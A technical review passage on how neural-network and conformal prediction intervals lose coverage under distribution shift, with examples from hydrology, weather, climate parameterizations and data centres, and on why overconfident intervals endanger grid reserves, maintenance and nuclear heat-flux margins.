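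### A ceiling on predicted floods

Some networks can't predict values above a certain limit, however unusual the input. *The need for uncertainty*, a February 2026 preprint by Baste, Lerch and colleagues, describes such a limit, which they had found a year earlier in an LSTM for Swiss rivers. They replaced the heaviest rainfall in the test period with artificial storms of a severity expected once every 50, 100 or 300 years. The predicted flow never rose above about 60 millimetres a day (the volume of water divided by the area that drains into the river), although the training data contained flows of up to about 180.

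The limit follows from the design of the network. Each unit that feeds the final layer has an output hᵢ between −1 and 1, and the predicted flow is a weighted sum of these outputs:

flow = b + Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ ≤ b + Σᵢ |wᵢ|

More rain pushes the units closer to their limits but never past them. For the Swiss network, the theoretical ceiling was about 75 millimetres a day. Training could in principle have made the weights larger, but the biggest floods are so rare that they probably had little influence on the weights. Baste and colleagues tried more training data, a different measure of error and different activation functions, and each helped only slightly.

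Sampling the weights would not remove the ceiling, because each draw has its own ceiling and every percentile of the sampled flows lies below the highest ceiling. Suppose a network has a ceiling of 75 and 64 weights in its final layer, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. If the weights are independent, as in mean-field inference, the ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √64 = 0.8. The highest ceiling among 100 draws would be about 77.

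Correlated weights would help somewhat. If all 64 rose and fell together, the standard deviation of the ceiling would be 6.4 and the highest of 100 draws would reach about 91, only half the largest recorded flow. The data would also tend to rule out such a posterior, because raising all the weights together would usually change the predictions for ordinary days. A deep ensemble has the same problem, since all its members share the design and the training data.

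A noise term can extend above the ceiling, and the newer networks from Baste and colleagues include one. Their weights are fixed, but they output a probability distribution for each day's flow. The researchers trained them on data from 196 Swiss catchments up to 1995 and tested them on data from 2000 to 2020. On the highest 0.1% of test flows, a network that predicts a single value was too low 94% of the time, by about 21 millimetres a day on average, and never predicted more than 72 millimetres a day. About 67% of the same flows lay within the 99th percentile of the distribution from the best-calibrated new network.

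The researchers picked those days because the flow turned out high, so 99% is the wrong benchmark for that 67%. If every day had the same, perfectly calibrated forecast, all of the top 0.1% of flows would lie above its 99th percentile. The results for all days are better evidence of a fault. About twice as many flows as expected fell near the top of the forecast distribution, so its upper tail was too thin.

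The wider distribution still has a limit, though a higher one. For the logistic distribution in the best-calibrated network, the 99th percentile is the centre plus 4.6 times the scale, and the network computes both the centre and the scale from the same bounded units.

### Record-breaking weather

Networks that forecast global weather seem to have a similar problem. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a paper in *Science Advances* by Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer, Jakob Zscheischler and Sebastian Engelke, compares AI models trained on weather from 1979 to 2017 with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. According to AlphaGalileo's summary, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* (2026), the AI models were more accurate in typical conditions but made consistently larger errors in forecasting the intensity and frequency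 of extreme temperatures and winds.

Zhang's explanation is that the AI models tend to stay within the range of past extremes, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". A physics-based model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations that apply at any temperature, so it has no such limit. If this explanation is right, sampling weights would help only when some of the sampled networks predicted values beyond past extremes. The study compared forecast errors and did not test intervals.

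A second possible explanation is that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. That average understates extremes even when the training data include events just as severe. HRES doesn't have this problem because its forecast is a single realistic outcome, not an average. An ensemble with well-calibrated noise could correct the understatement without any ability to extrapolate. The three extreme events in the tests of BEAST aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because they were individual cases rather than a systematic sample of records.

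In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test whether networks underestimate extreme rain because their training data lack extremes. They train one network on rainfall from a detailed climate simulation of western Europe and a second on the same data with the heaviest rain masked out. They then compare both with the full simulation on return levels, the amounts of rain that occur on average once in a given number of years. If only the second network's return levels are too low, the missing extremes are the cause. If both networks' levels are too low, averaging or some other fault of the network must contribute.

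### An ocean circulation that collapses

Two older studies tested sampled-weight models on a changed climate or regime, using much smaller networks than BEAST. Kieckhefen and colleagues tested BEAST only on recent weather.

Dräger and Sonnewald (2024), in *The Importance of Architecture Choice in Deep Learning for Climate Applications*, studied the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that brings warm water to Europe and the east coast of the United States. They simulated it with a classic model of two boxes of seawater. In its simpler version, the flow between the boxes is

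q = k(βΔS − αΔT)

where ΔS and ΔT are the differences in salt content and temperature and the other symbols are constants. Added fresh water changes ΔS and can make the circulation collapse and later recover. The researchers trained an ordinary network, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network on the first 70% of each simulation and tested them on the rest, under six patterns of change. They plotted uncertainty bands but did not measure coverage.

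The Bayesian network did worst. Its predictions were inaccurate and often very uncertain, and it smoothed over collapses that the other two reproduced well. The high uncertainty is the opposite of the overconfidence that critics of mean-field inference expect. The poor accuracy is suspicious, because some of the tasks were very easy. When fresh water alone drives the simpler version, ΔT decays to zero and q equals kβΔS. One set of networks received ΔS as an input, so they only had to learn a linear relationship.

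A Bayesian network that can't learn a straight line probably has a training problem, and its uncertainty is weak evidence about the exact posterior. Dräger and Sonnewald also attribute the result to tuning rather than to Bayesian networks in general. When they changed the standard deviation of the prior, the predictions ranged from fairly good to nearly constant.

The deep ensemble had a more worrying failure in a simulation where the size of the freshwater swings changed over time. When they worked from the physical inputs, all three networks missed a collapse and recovery in the test period, and the ensemble showed only slight uncertainty there. This was only one event, but forecasters would most want a warning of events like it.

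### Gravity waves in a warmer climate

The clearest climate test comes from *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2023). Atmospheric gravity waves are ripples that form when air flows over mountains or when storms and weather fronts disturb it. They change the wind high above the ground, but many are too small for a climate model to simulate directly, so the model estimates their effect with separate formulas. Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate these formulas in WACCM, a climate model that extends high into the atmosphere.

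They trained on six years of a simulation with pre-industrial levels of carbon dioxide and tested on two later years. A second simulation had four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 °C warmer. Both simulations used the same formulas, so the relation between input and outcome did not change. The formulas also contain no measurement noise, so the spread of the forecasts should account for their whole error.

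A Bayesian network with mean-field inference, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and a variational autoencoder each made 1,000 predictions per case. The variational autoencoder compresses each input into a short random code and predicts from draws of that code, while its weights stay fixed. The table gives results for the original climate. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions.

| Network | Spread-skill ratio, storm waves | Spread-skill ratio, front waves | R², storm waves | R², front waves |
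|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, mean-field | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Most of the ratios were well below 1 before the climate changed. Still, predictions with larger spread tended to have larger errors in all three networks, so a user could have rejected those whose spread exceeded a threshold.

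In the warmer climate, that threshold would have kept working for waves from weather fronts but not for waves from storms. At the same level of uncertainty, the Bayesian and dropout networks made much larger errors on storm waves than before. Sun and colleagues call them "confidently wrong". The autoencoder's errors grew less at a given level of uncertainty, and its uncertainty rose considerably, which gave some warning of the new conditions. Sun and colleagues caution that this was one test case and that better tuning might narrow the gap.

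The difference between the two kinds of wave comes from their inputs, which required the networks to extrapolate for storms but hardly at all for fronts. Sun and colleagues compared the outlying values in each climate by their Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. In the warmer climate, the average distance of these outliers was 3.6 times as large for the heat released by storms, which drives the storm waves, but only 1.1 times as large for the corresponding measure of weather fronts.

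This result counts directly against the hope of Clare and colleagues that users could judge from a Bayesian network's uncertainty when to rely on it in a changed climate. A new relation between input and outcome can't explain the failure, so the cause must be the inference, the prior or the network itself. The inference is an obvious candidate, because the Bayesian network's prior was centred on the weights of an ordinary trained network, so it probably sampled around one solution, as dropout does. But the experiment can't establish whether the inference was the cause, because it included neither a deep ensemble nor accurate posterior sampling.

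Data from the new climate did restore accuracy. For storm waves, the R² of an ordinary network had dropped from 0.93 to 0.79 under warming. Sun and colleagues retrained only its first hidden layer on one month of the warmer simulation, about 1% as much data as the original training used, and R² recovered to 0.91. For the largest 0.1% of values, R² had dropped from 0.72 to 0.36 and recovered only to 0.51, or to 0.68 when large values were given extra weight in training. Climate modellers can get that month of data by simulating the future climate, but a power plant operator can't collect data on a hot day until it happens.

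## The view that past data alone cannot guarantee coverage

A power plant's operator has no outcomes from record-breaking days to learn from until the first one occurs, whichever forecasting method is in use. Lawal and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of guaranteed coverage under extrapolation to the problem itself rather than to particular methods. The coverage theorem's third premise is that the old relation between input and outcome still holds, and past data cannot confirm this for conditions they do not include.

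### Two laws that fit the same records

Suppose the plant's records stop at 30 °C and the operator needs an interval for 35 °C. Two physical laws, A and B, give the same output at every temperature up to 30 °C, but at 35 °C law B gives M megawatts less, perhaps because a protective system throttles the turbine on very hot days. The records look the same under either law, so a program that computes its interval from them behaves the same way in both cases.

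A guarantee of 95% coverage has to hold under either law. Leaving noise aside, the interval may miss A's value at most 5% of the time and B's value at most 5% of the time. It must therefore contain both at least 90% of the time:

P(width ≥ M) ≥ 0.90

Nothing in the records limits M, so this has to hold however large M is. A program with the guarantee must therefore give an infinitely wide interval at least 90% of the time.

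Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) argue more generally, in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, that the data do not determine the average outcome or its percentiles outside the range of the training inputs. Assuming that the curve is smooth is enough to fill a small gap between recorded temperatures, but not to extrapolate beyond them, because two smooth curves can be identical up to 30 °C and differ above it.

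Coverage may still be good without a guarantee. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose predictions are always wrong by exactly one unit. An interval that extends one unit either side of each prediction then contains every outcome, however far the inputs shift. But the operator can't tell from the cool hours whether the plant's forecasts have this property.

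Under extrapolation, a program can at least detect that 35 °C is outside the records and withhold an interval. Conditional shift is worse because no input looks unusual. Suppose laws A and B agree until 1 December and afterwards give different results at the same temperatures. A program could then guarantee coverage only by withholding an interval in every future case.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without a prior, a posterior or even a good network, but it needs an assumption about the new cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For 95% intervals it works as follows:

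1. Train the model on part of the records and set aside n other cases.
2. Compute the absolute error of the model's prediction for each of the n cases.
3. Sort the errors and find the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, give the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With 99 set-aside cases, q is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With fewer than 19 set-aside cases, the position in step 3 is greater than n, so the interval is infinite.

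The method can also use the uncertainty from a sampled-weight model. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, divided each error by the standard deviation from Monte Carlo dropout before sorting, then multiplied q by the standard deviation for the new case. In simulations of heat conduction, the 90% intervals covered 89.1% of values. Dropout determined where the intervals were wide, but the held-out errors set their overall scale, so on a record-breaking day that scale would still come from errors in cool hours.

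### What counts as a similar case

Exchangeability can easily fail even when conditions don't change, for example when engineers set interval widths using random rows of data instead of whole engines. Across the conformal methods that Lawal and colleagues tested, this mistake lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points. It also made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower, so anyone comparing only widths would have preferred the faulty version.

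Volkov and colleagues found a much larger loss of coverage in data on the tensile strength of steel. They used a conformal method with boosted decision trees to produce nominal 90% intervals, and held out progressively less familiar groups of records for testing. A source is a group of records with a common origin, such as one laboratory.

| What the test held back | Coverage | Average width (megapascals) |
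|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole sources | 37.6% | 412 |

For an unseen source, coverage was 52.4 percentage points below the nominal level. The intervals were only 9% wider than on random records, while the root mean squared error of a similar model rose from 114 to 277 megapascals. If errors are Gaussian, a 90% interval must be 3.29 times as wide as the root mean squared error, or about 910 megapascals for a new source. Volkov and colleagues don't claim to know why new sources are so hard to predict. The steels may differ, or the laboratories may have measured them differently, which would be a conditional shift.

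They also simulated 12 groups of cases with a known relation between input and outcome. Coverage was 90.6% for random cases but averaged 54.3% for two groups held back at random. Coverage for the held-back groups had a standard deviation of 28.5 points between runs, so good coverage at one new site would be weak evidence of good coverage at the next.

### Weighting the old cases

Weighted conformal prediction replaces exchangeability with the assumption of covariate shift. If warm hours are three times as common in deployment as in the records, each warm set-aside hour should count three times. In general, the weight w(x) is the probability of input x among the new cases divided by its probability among the old ones. Each set-aside case i gets the share

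pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new case gets a share too, in proportion to w(x), and because its error is unknown the method treats that error as infinite. The interval then extends to the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 95%.

Under this rule, the interval is infinite when the new case's own share of the weight exceeds 5%, because the shares of the finite errors then add up to less than 95%. That happens when w(x) is more than one nineteenth of the total weight of the set-aside cases. With 100 set-aside hours of average weight 1, the limit on w(x) is about 5.3. A temperature that never occurred in the records has an infinite weight, so its interval is infinite.

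The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the coverage guarantee for known weights. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. This requires a batch of new inputs but not their outcomes.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of airfoil noise, resampling the test cases to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. One of their classifiers sometimes assigned a 100% probability that a case was new, which implied an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 99% to avoid numerical problems. With a large enough set of old cases, such a cap would also prevent the infinite intervals that should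 signal extrapolation.

### How often the method abstains

Lawal and colleagues included a weighted conformal method in their benchmark. Under hard shift, the method abstained on an average of 85% of cases across the seven datasets. The last column gives the coverage of its 95% intervals on the remaining cases.

| Dataset | Abstained, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage when it answered, hard shift |
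|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 76% | 100% | – |
| Ship's gas turbine | 0% | 100% | – |
| Turbofan engines | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Abstaining was the right response on the five extrapolation datasets, but it isn't a complete safeguard. On the concrete dataset, the method still gave answers for about eight samples per run, although every one had cured for longer than any sample in training. The estimated weights for those samples must have been finite.

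Coverage was good on the turbofan and air-quality data, but the method did not guarantee it. Its weights depend only on the inputs, so they can't correct for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. A sensor that aged faster could have produced readings just as similar to past data, but with much worse coverage.

Abstention under soft shift had a different cause. Unequal weights leave the method relying on a few old cases, and a common formula expresses how many equally weighted cases they are worth:

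effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

On the building-energy data this number was only 12, fewer than the 19 equally weighted cases needed for a finite 95% interval. Better weights would not have helped. Using the exact weights on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew them raised abstention slightly, from 26% to 28%. With abstention, the method covered 95% of the cases it answered, while the unweighted version covered 91% of all cases.

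An operator who gets an infinite interval still has to schedule the plant. Lawal and colleagues suggest falling back on a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review or a new measurement, and recommend reporting how often the method abstains.

### Tuning on past data

The two-laws argument also applies to choosing a model's settings. A network's score on held-back cool hours is the same under both laws, so we can't use it to tell which settings suit the hot day. Lawal and colleagues measured how well improvements on held-back training-domain data predicted improvements on the test data. The rank correlation was 0.33 in distribution, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Tuned settings beat the defaults in 59%, 58% and 49% of cases respectively.

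Choosing settings on past data changed coverage by an average near zero, but individual gains and losses were large. For a conformal version of the Gaussian process, choosing the kernel this way cut hard-shift coverage on the ship's turbine from 100% to 54%, but raised it on the building-energy data from 25% to 72%. The dropout rate and the standard deviation of the Bayesian network's prior were also tuned this way.

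### Rescaling with new measurements

A few outcomes from the new conditions can show how much wider the intervals should be. The simplest correction multiplies every width by one factor, estimated from the ratio of actual errors to predicted standard deviations. With m independent Gaussian errors, the factor has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2m), or 22% for ten measurements. If the factor is too small by that amount, a nominal 95% interval covers 87%. Conformal prediction on the new outcomes alone would restore a coverage guarantee for similar cases, but it needs at least 19 outcomes for 95% intervals and nine for 90%.

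Rescaling suits a method like the deep ensemble, whose interval widths ranked its errors fairly well under hard shift, but it can't make a bad forecast useful. New measurements may help more when used for retraining, as they did for the gravity-wave networks of Sun and colleagues.

A few outcomes can reveal a severe failure. Volkov and colleagues suggest monitoring the recent coverage of 90% intervals and investigating when it falls below 85%. They have not established the false-alarm rate, but it is easy to calculate if outcomes are independent. Coverage of correct intervals would fall below 85% in about 4% of batches of 100. Five or more misses in the first ten outcomes would occur in only about one in 600 batches if coverage were really 90%, but most of the time if it were 37.6%.

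These measurements have to come from the conditions the forecaster cares about. Outcomes measured at 33 °C extend the record only to 33 °C, so the two-laws argument still applies at 35 °C.

### Correcting the intervals online

Some forecasters get an outcome every hour and can keep adjusting their intervals. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate αₜ that the program uses at time t:

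αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the intended miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, set to 0.005. For 95% intervals, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.00025. The interval becomes infinite if αₜ falls below zero, which takes 11 misses in a row from a starting value of 0.05.

Because αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, hits and misses have to balance in the long run. Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate over T forecasts differs from α by at most

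(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

with no assumption about the data. For these settings the bound is 191/T, so guaranteeing coverage within one percentage point takes about 19,100 hourly outcomes, or more than two years.

The guarantee can hold even when the intervals are useless. Suppose every finite interval misses. Once αₜ is near zero, each miss makes the next 19 or so intervals infinite, and the long-run coverage is exactly 95%. The guarantee also averages over time, so overly wide intervals in the autumn can offset misses during a heatwave.

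This doesn't contradict the two-laws argument, because the method uses outcomes from the new conditions and promises nothing about the next one.

### A data centre with a changed workload

Online correction worked well in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a study that forecast the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors. The average number in use rose from about 250 to about 350 in mid-May 2021. The researchers trained on data from March to June and tested on data from August and September.

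Their correction shifts each forecast percentile by the same percentile of the errors from the previous 14 days, using only errors from periods with a similar workload where possible. On the hardest task, hourly forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, it raised the coverage of the boosted decision trees' 90% intervals from 63.4% to 87.3%. In the workload type with the lowest coverage, it raised coverage from 57.3% to 82.2%.

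A neural network that received the previous 24 hours of data produced intervals that covered 87.6% of the observed values without correction, probably because its inputs reflected the current workload. Correcting the intervals barely changed their coverage but widened them from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts.

The conditions favoured correction. The workload had risen more than two months before the test began, and about 39% of the training period came after the rise. At the start of the test, the correction could already use two weeks of errors from the new level. The study shows that recent errors can be used to correct intervals after a lasting change, but it didn't test the first days after the change.

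### When outcomes arrive too late

The error of a day-ahead forecast isn't known until the next day. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that with a delay of τ steps, Gibbs and Candès's method splits into τ separate sequences. Hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead therefore have one sequence for each hour of the day, each updated once a day.

If every noon interval misses during a five-day heatwave, the program will have lowered αₜ from 0.05 to 0.031 by the fifth noon, after four misses. This widens the interval only from the 95% level to the 96.9% level, and the heatwave ends before the correction has much effect. A larger step size would speed up the correction but make the widths less stable in ordinary weather.

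El Halabi and Brandt propose comparing the delay with how long past errors stay informative. A ten-hour delay matters little if forecasts err in the same direction for a week, but it makes correction nearly useless if errors fade within three hours. In their simulations, the ratio of the delay to this time explained performance well when errors faded steadily, but explained overall performance less well when the size of the errors fluctuated or the process switched between states.

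Some physical forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes before a decision has to be made. An engine's true remaining life becomes known only when it fails. A cheap air-quality sensor's estimates cannot be checked at all once engineers remove the certified analyser beside it.

### Physical constraints

Physical knowledge can help before the first new outcome arrives. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the slope beyond the range of the records is never more extreme than the slopes within it. Suppose a plant's average output is 440 megawatts at 30 °C and falls by between 1 and 2.5 megawatts per degree in the records. Under this assumption, its average output at 35 °C must lie between 427.5 and 435 megawatts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 megawatts, applying the same slope limits to the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles gives a prediction interval from about 420 to 443 megawatts. The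 interval covers at least 95% of outcomes if the assumption holds and there are enough data to estimate the limits.

They also measure extrapolation by dividing the gap between the limits by the noise standard deviation, and advise caution when this ratio is above 1. Here it is 7.5/4, or about 1.9.

The assumption can easily be false. In the earlier example of a straight-line model that omits a small curve, an upper limit based on the steepest recorded slope would be about 8 units below the true average at x = 10. Limiting the curvature instead would be correct there, but the curve was too faint to measure with 30 noisy readings.

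*Engression* (2023) instead assumes that noise acts on the input before the nonlinear relation is applied. Outcomes near the edge of the training range then contain some information about the relation just beyond it. On three datasets, its 95% intervals kept good coverage outside the training range, while those from three standard methods did not.

If the governing equation is known, a network's solution can be checked against it without observed outcomes. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measures how far the solution is from satisfying the equation and uses this mismatch as the conformal score. An engineer can compute the score for new conditions, so the calibration cases can resemble the test cases. But the guarantee applies to the mismatch, not to the temperature or pressure itself. A solution that is 10 degrees too hot everywhere still satisfies the heat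 equation exactly, so only the starting and boundary conditions would reveal the error.

*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) computes its score by dividing the ordinary error by a term that grows with the same mismatch, so the intervals are wider where the network violates the equation. This makes the widths more useful, but the coverage guarantee still requires exchangeable outcomes.

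Mouli and colleagues use conservation laws to correct the predictions of neural operators. Suppose two regions must contain 10 units of heat in total, and a network predicts 4 and 5, with independent error variances of 1 and 3. Bayes' rule divides the missing unit in proportion to the variances, giving 4.25 and 5.75. Corrections of this kind made predictions up to 34% more accurate outside the training range. They depend on the relative sizes of the variances being right, and the conserved total alone doesn't determine how much heat is in each region.

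A sensor may stay stable while the concentrations it measures change. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) assumes that a given true concentration keeps producing the same distribution of readings. Even then, the same reading can imply a different concentration in winter, when high concentrations may be more common. The method corrects for such changes, but the correction can be unstable when the outcome is continuous. An ageing sensor like the one in the air-quality data would violate the assumption.

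### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept the two-laws argument in full, because a prior is information from outside the data. Suppose law A predicts 436 megawatts for the hot day and law B predicts 420, with a noise standard deviation of 4. Both laws fit the cool hours equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If an engineer gave law A a probability of 97% beforehand, that probability is still 97% after any number of cool hours.

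A 95% interval centred on law A's prediction then runs from about 427 to 445 megawatts. It covers 98% of outcomes at plants that follow law A and about 5% at plants that follow law B. If 97% of plants really follow law A, average coverage is 95%, in line with the coverage theorem. A Bayesian interval does not guarantee 95% coverage under each law separately, which is the standard used in the two-laws argument.

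On this reading, the argument shows only that some assumption is necessary. Pfister and Bühlmann compare their limit on slopes to a prior that gives zero probability to steeper relations. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, and its weighted version assumes covariate shift. Needing an assumption therefore doesn't make Bayesian neural networks worse than these methods, although their users may not notice which assumption they have made.

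The remaining dispute is whether a prior on weights can express the right assumption. An engineer may know that output falls as the air gets hotter. A Gaussian prior centred on zero can't express this, because reversing the signs of all the final-layer weights leaves a network's prior probability unchanged. If the training data contain no temperatures above 30 °C, a hidden unit that switches on only above that temperature is still as likely to raise output as to lower it in the posterior. Changing the prior's standard deviation changes the likely size of the effect but doesn't make a fall more likely than a rise.

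Defenders of Bayesian neural networks can restrict the signs of the weights or put the prior on functions instead of weights. Mouli and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about weights reliably produces the right uncertainty about outputs, and prefer to apply the physical law directly to the predictions. The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues can't settle the matter, because they used past data to choose the prior's standard deviation from three values. A fairer test would build physical knowledge into the prior before any hot-day data were available, then compare the network's coverage on hot days with that of the same network under a default prior.

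## Why overconfident intervals endanger engineered systems

Decisions such as how much spare capacity to arrange for a hot day usually depend on one end of the interval, so an error in the interval's width directly affects them.

### From an interval to a decision

A designer may size a part for the upper end of the predicted load, and a grid operator may hold enough reserve to meet the upper end of predicted demand. If the interval is too narrow, the safety margin is too small, and the problem can go unnoticed until the actual load or demand exceeds what was planned for.

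Maintenance planners use the lower end of a prediction interval to decide when to schedule a repair. Suppose a network predicts that an engine has 200 flights left, with a standard deviation of 20. The lower end of the 95% interval is 161 flights, and an airline that schedules the repair for that point accepts a 2.5% chance that the engine fails earlier. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 60, the chance is 26%.

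Overconfident intervals can cause both false alarms and missed ones. Some alarms sound when a reading falls outside the interval. If coverage is 54%, such an alarm sounds in 46% of hours on a healthy machine, and the staff will soon ignore it. Other alarms sound when the upper end of the forecast interval reaches a limit. If the interval is too narrow, they sound too late or not at all.

A control system may also hand over to a human or a simpler controller when the interval gets too wide. This works only if unfamiliar conditions widen the interval. In the benchmark by Basora and colleagues, the interval did not widen for the three engines with unfamiliar wear, so a width-based trigger would probably have left the network in control. Abstention can also trigger the handover, but only when the method detects that a case is unfamiliar.

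### Reserve for 100 hours of heat

Suppose the errors in forecasts of electricity demand during a heatwave are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The operator holds enough reserve to cover demand up to the upper end of a 95% interval. A correct interval extends 19.6 megawatts above the forecast, and the reserve falls short in about 2.5% of hours.

Now suppose the interval covers only 54% of outcomes, which was the Bayesian network's average coverage under hard shift in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. The interval then extends 7.4 megawatts above the forecast, and the operator can expect 23 shortfalls. In another 23 hours, demand falls below the interval, which wastes some reserve but leaves nobody without power.

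The same 54% coverage can also come with 46 shortfalls. This happens if the interval has its full width but every forecast is 18.6 megawatts too low, because practically all the misses are then upward. If every forecast is too high by the same amount, there are almost no shortfalls. An operator therefore needs to know the one-sided coverage, the share of outcomes below the interval's upper end, which most of the studies of shift do not report. Extrapolation often pushes errors to one side, as in the building-energy data, where three very different methods all predicted too little heating.

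An interval that is too narrow can be worse than no interval. An operator with a single-number forecast knows it will be wrong and may add a customary margin of, say, 15 megawatts. Demand would exceed the forecast by more than that in about seven of the 100 hours. Replacing that margin with the 7.4-megawatt interval halves the reserve and more than triples the number of shortfalls. This harm depends on the operator trusting the interval, and an operator who had checked its coverage in past heatwaves might keep the old margin.

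### Misses that come together

Shortfalls may do more damage when they come in a row than when they are spread out, even if their expected number is the same. A battery that can cover one hour's shortfall may be empty after the second. Under distribution shift, misses tend to come in runs, and their cause may affect every site that the network serves.

Suppose an operator holds one shared power reserve for ten towns. Each town's forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 megawatts and a correct 95% interval. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 10 × √10 = 31.6 megawatts. A reserve of 62 megawatts then falls short in 2.5% of hours. If a heatwave causes the same error in every town, the standard deviation of the total is 100 megawatts, and the same reserve falls short in 27% of hours, even though each town's interval is still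 correct.

Sampled-weight models have an advantage here over methods that produce a separate interval for each town. Each set of weights gives forecasts for all ten towns, so a program can add up the forecasts within each draw and then compute percentiles of the totals. This preserves the errors that the towns share. Drawing new weights for each town would let those errors cancel, as drawing new weights at each step did in the sand tests. But if every draw contains the same mistake, the interval for the total will still be too narrow.

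### Rapid changes in wind power

Grid operators also hold reserve against ramps, which are large, sudden changes in wind power. *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) builds 80% intervals from the 10th and 90th percentiles predicted by boosted decision trees, and defines ramps as the 10% of cases with the largest change in power.

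| Forecast horizon | Coverage, all cases | Coverage, ramps | Average width, all cases (kW) | Average width, ramps (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 87.7% | 46.8% | 121 | 293 |
| 30 minutes | 87.1% | 45.9% | 229 | 479 |
| 60 minutes | 85.2% | 47.1% | 321 | 624 |

The misses were concentrated in ramps, the hours when reserve matters most. If ramps made up a tenth of the cases, they accounted for 36% to 43% of all the misses, and the intervals covered 89% to 92% of the other cases. An operator who looked only at the overall figures would think the intervals slightly too cautious.

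Much of the drop that Ali and colleagues attribute to a local shift in the data comes from how they selected the cases. They picked ramps by the change that actually occurred, which lowers coverage even for a perfectly calibrated forecast, as with the highest river flows in the Swiss study. The intervals were roughly twice as wide for ramps, so the model predicted some of them. A fairer test would select cases by what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as an approaching weather front. The model also has no sampled weights, so the result is not evidence against Bayesian networks, though it does show how average coverage can mislead an operator.

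### The heat limit in a nuclear reactor

Nuclear engineers have a long-established procedure for turning uncertainty into a safety margin. Water carries heat away from a reactor's fuel rods efficiently as long as it wets their surface. If the heat flux (the heat leaving each square metre per second) becomes too high, vapour covers the surface or the film of water on it dries out. Vapour removes heat poorly, so the rod's metal cladding suddenly gets much hotter and may weaken or melt. The heat flux at which this happens is called the critical heat flux.

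Engineers predict it with formulas fitted to experiments, called correlations, and compare the prediction with the actual heat flux:

ratio = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

The ratio should stay above 1 everywhere in the core. In an example from a draft guide by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a computer program calculates the ratio at 1,728 points for a test assembly with 25 rods. The lowest value marks the point closest to the limit.

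An error is dangerous only if the prediction puts the transition at a higher power than the real one. The guide calls such a prediction non-conservative, and calls one that puts the transition at a lower power conservative. Reaching the critical heat flux doesn't always damage the fuel at once, so the limit itself contains some margin.

### The 95/95 criterion

The NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), part of the plan its staff use to review reactor designs, sets a standard of at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod does not reach the transition during normal operation or expected disturbances. The plan also allows a limit that keeps at least 99.9% of the rods below the transition. It isn't binding, but an applicant who departs from it has to explain how the alternative meets the regulations.

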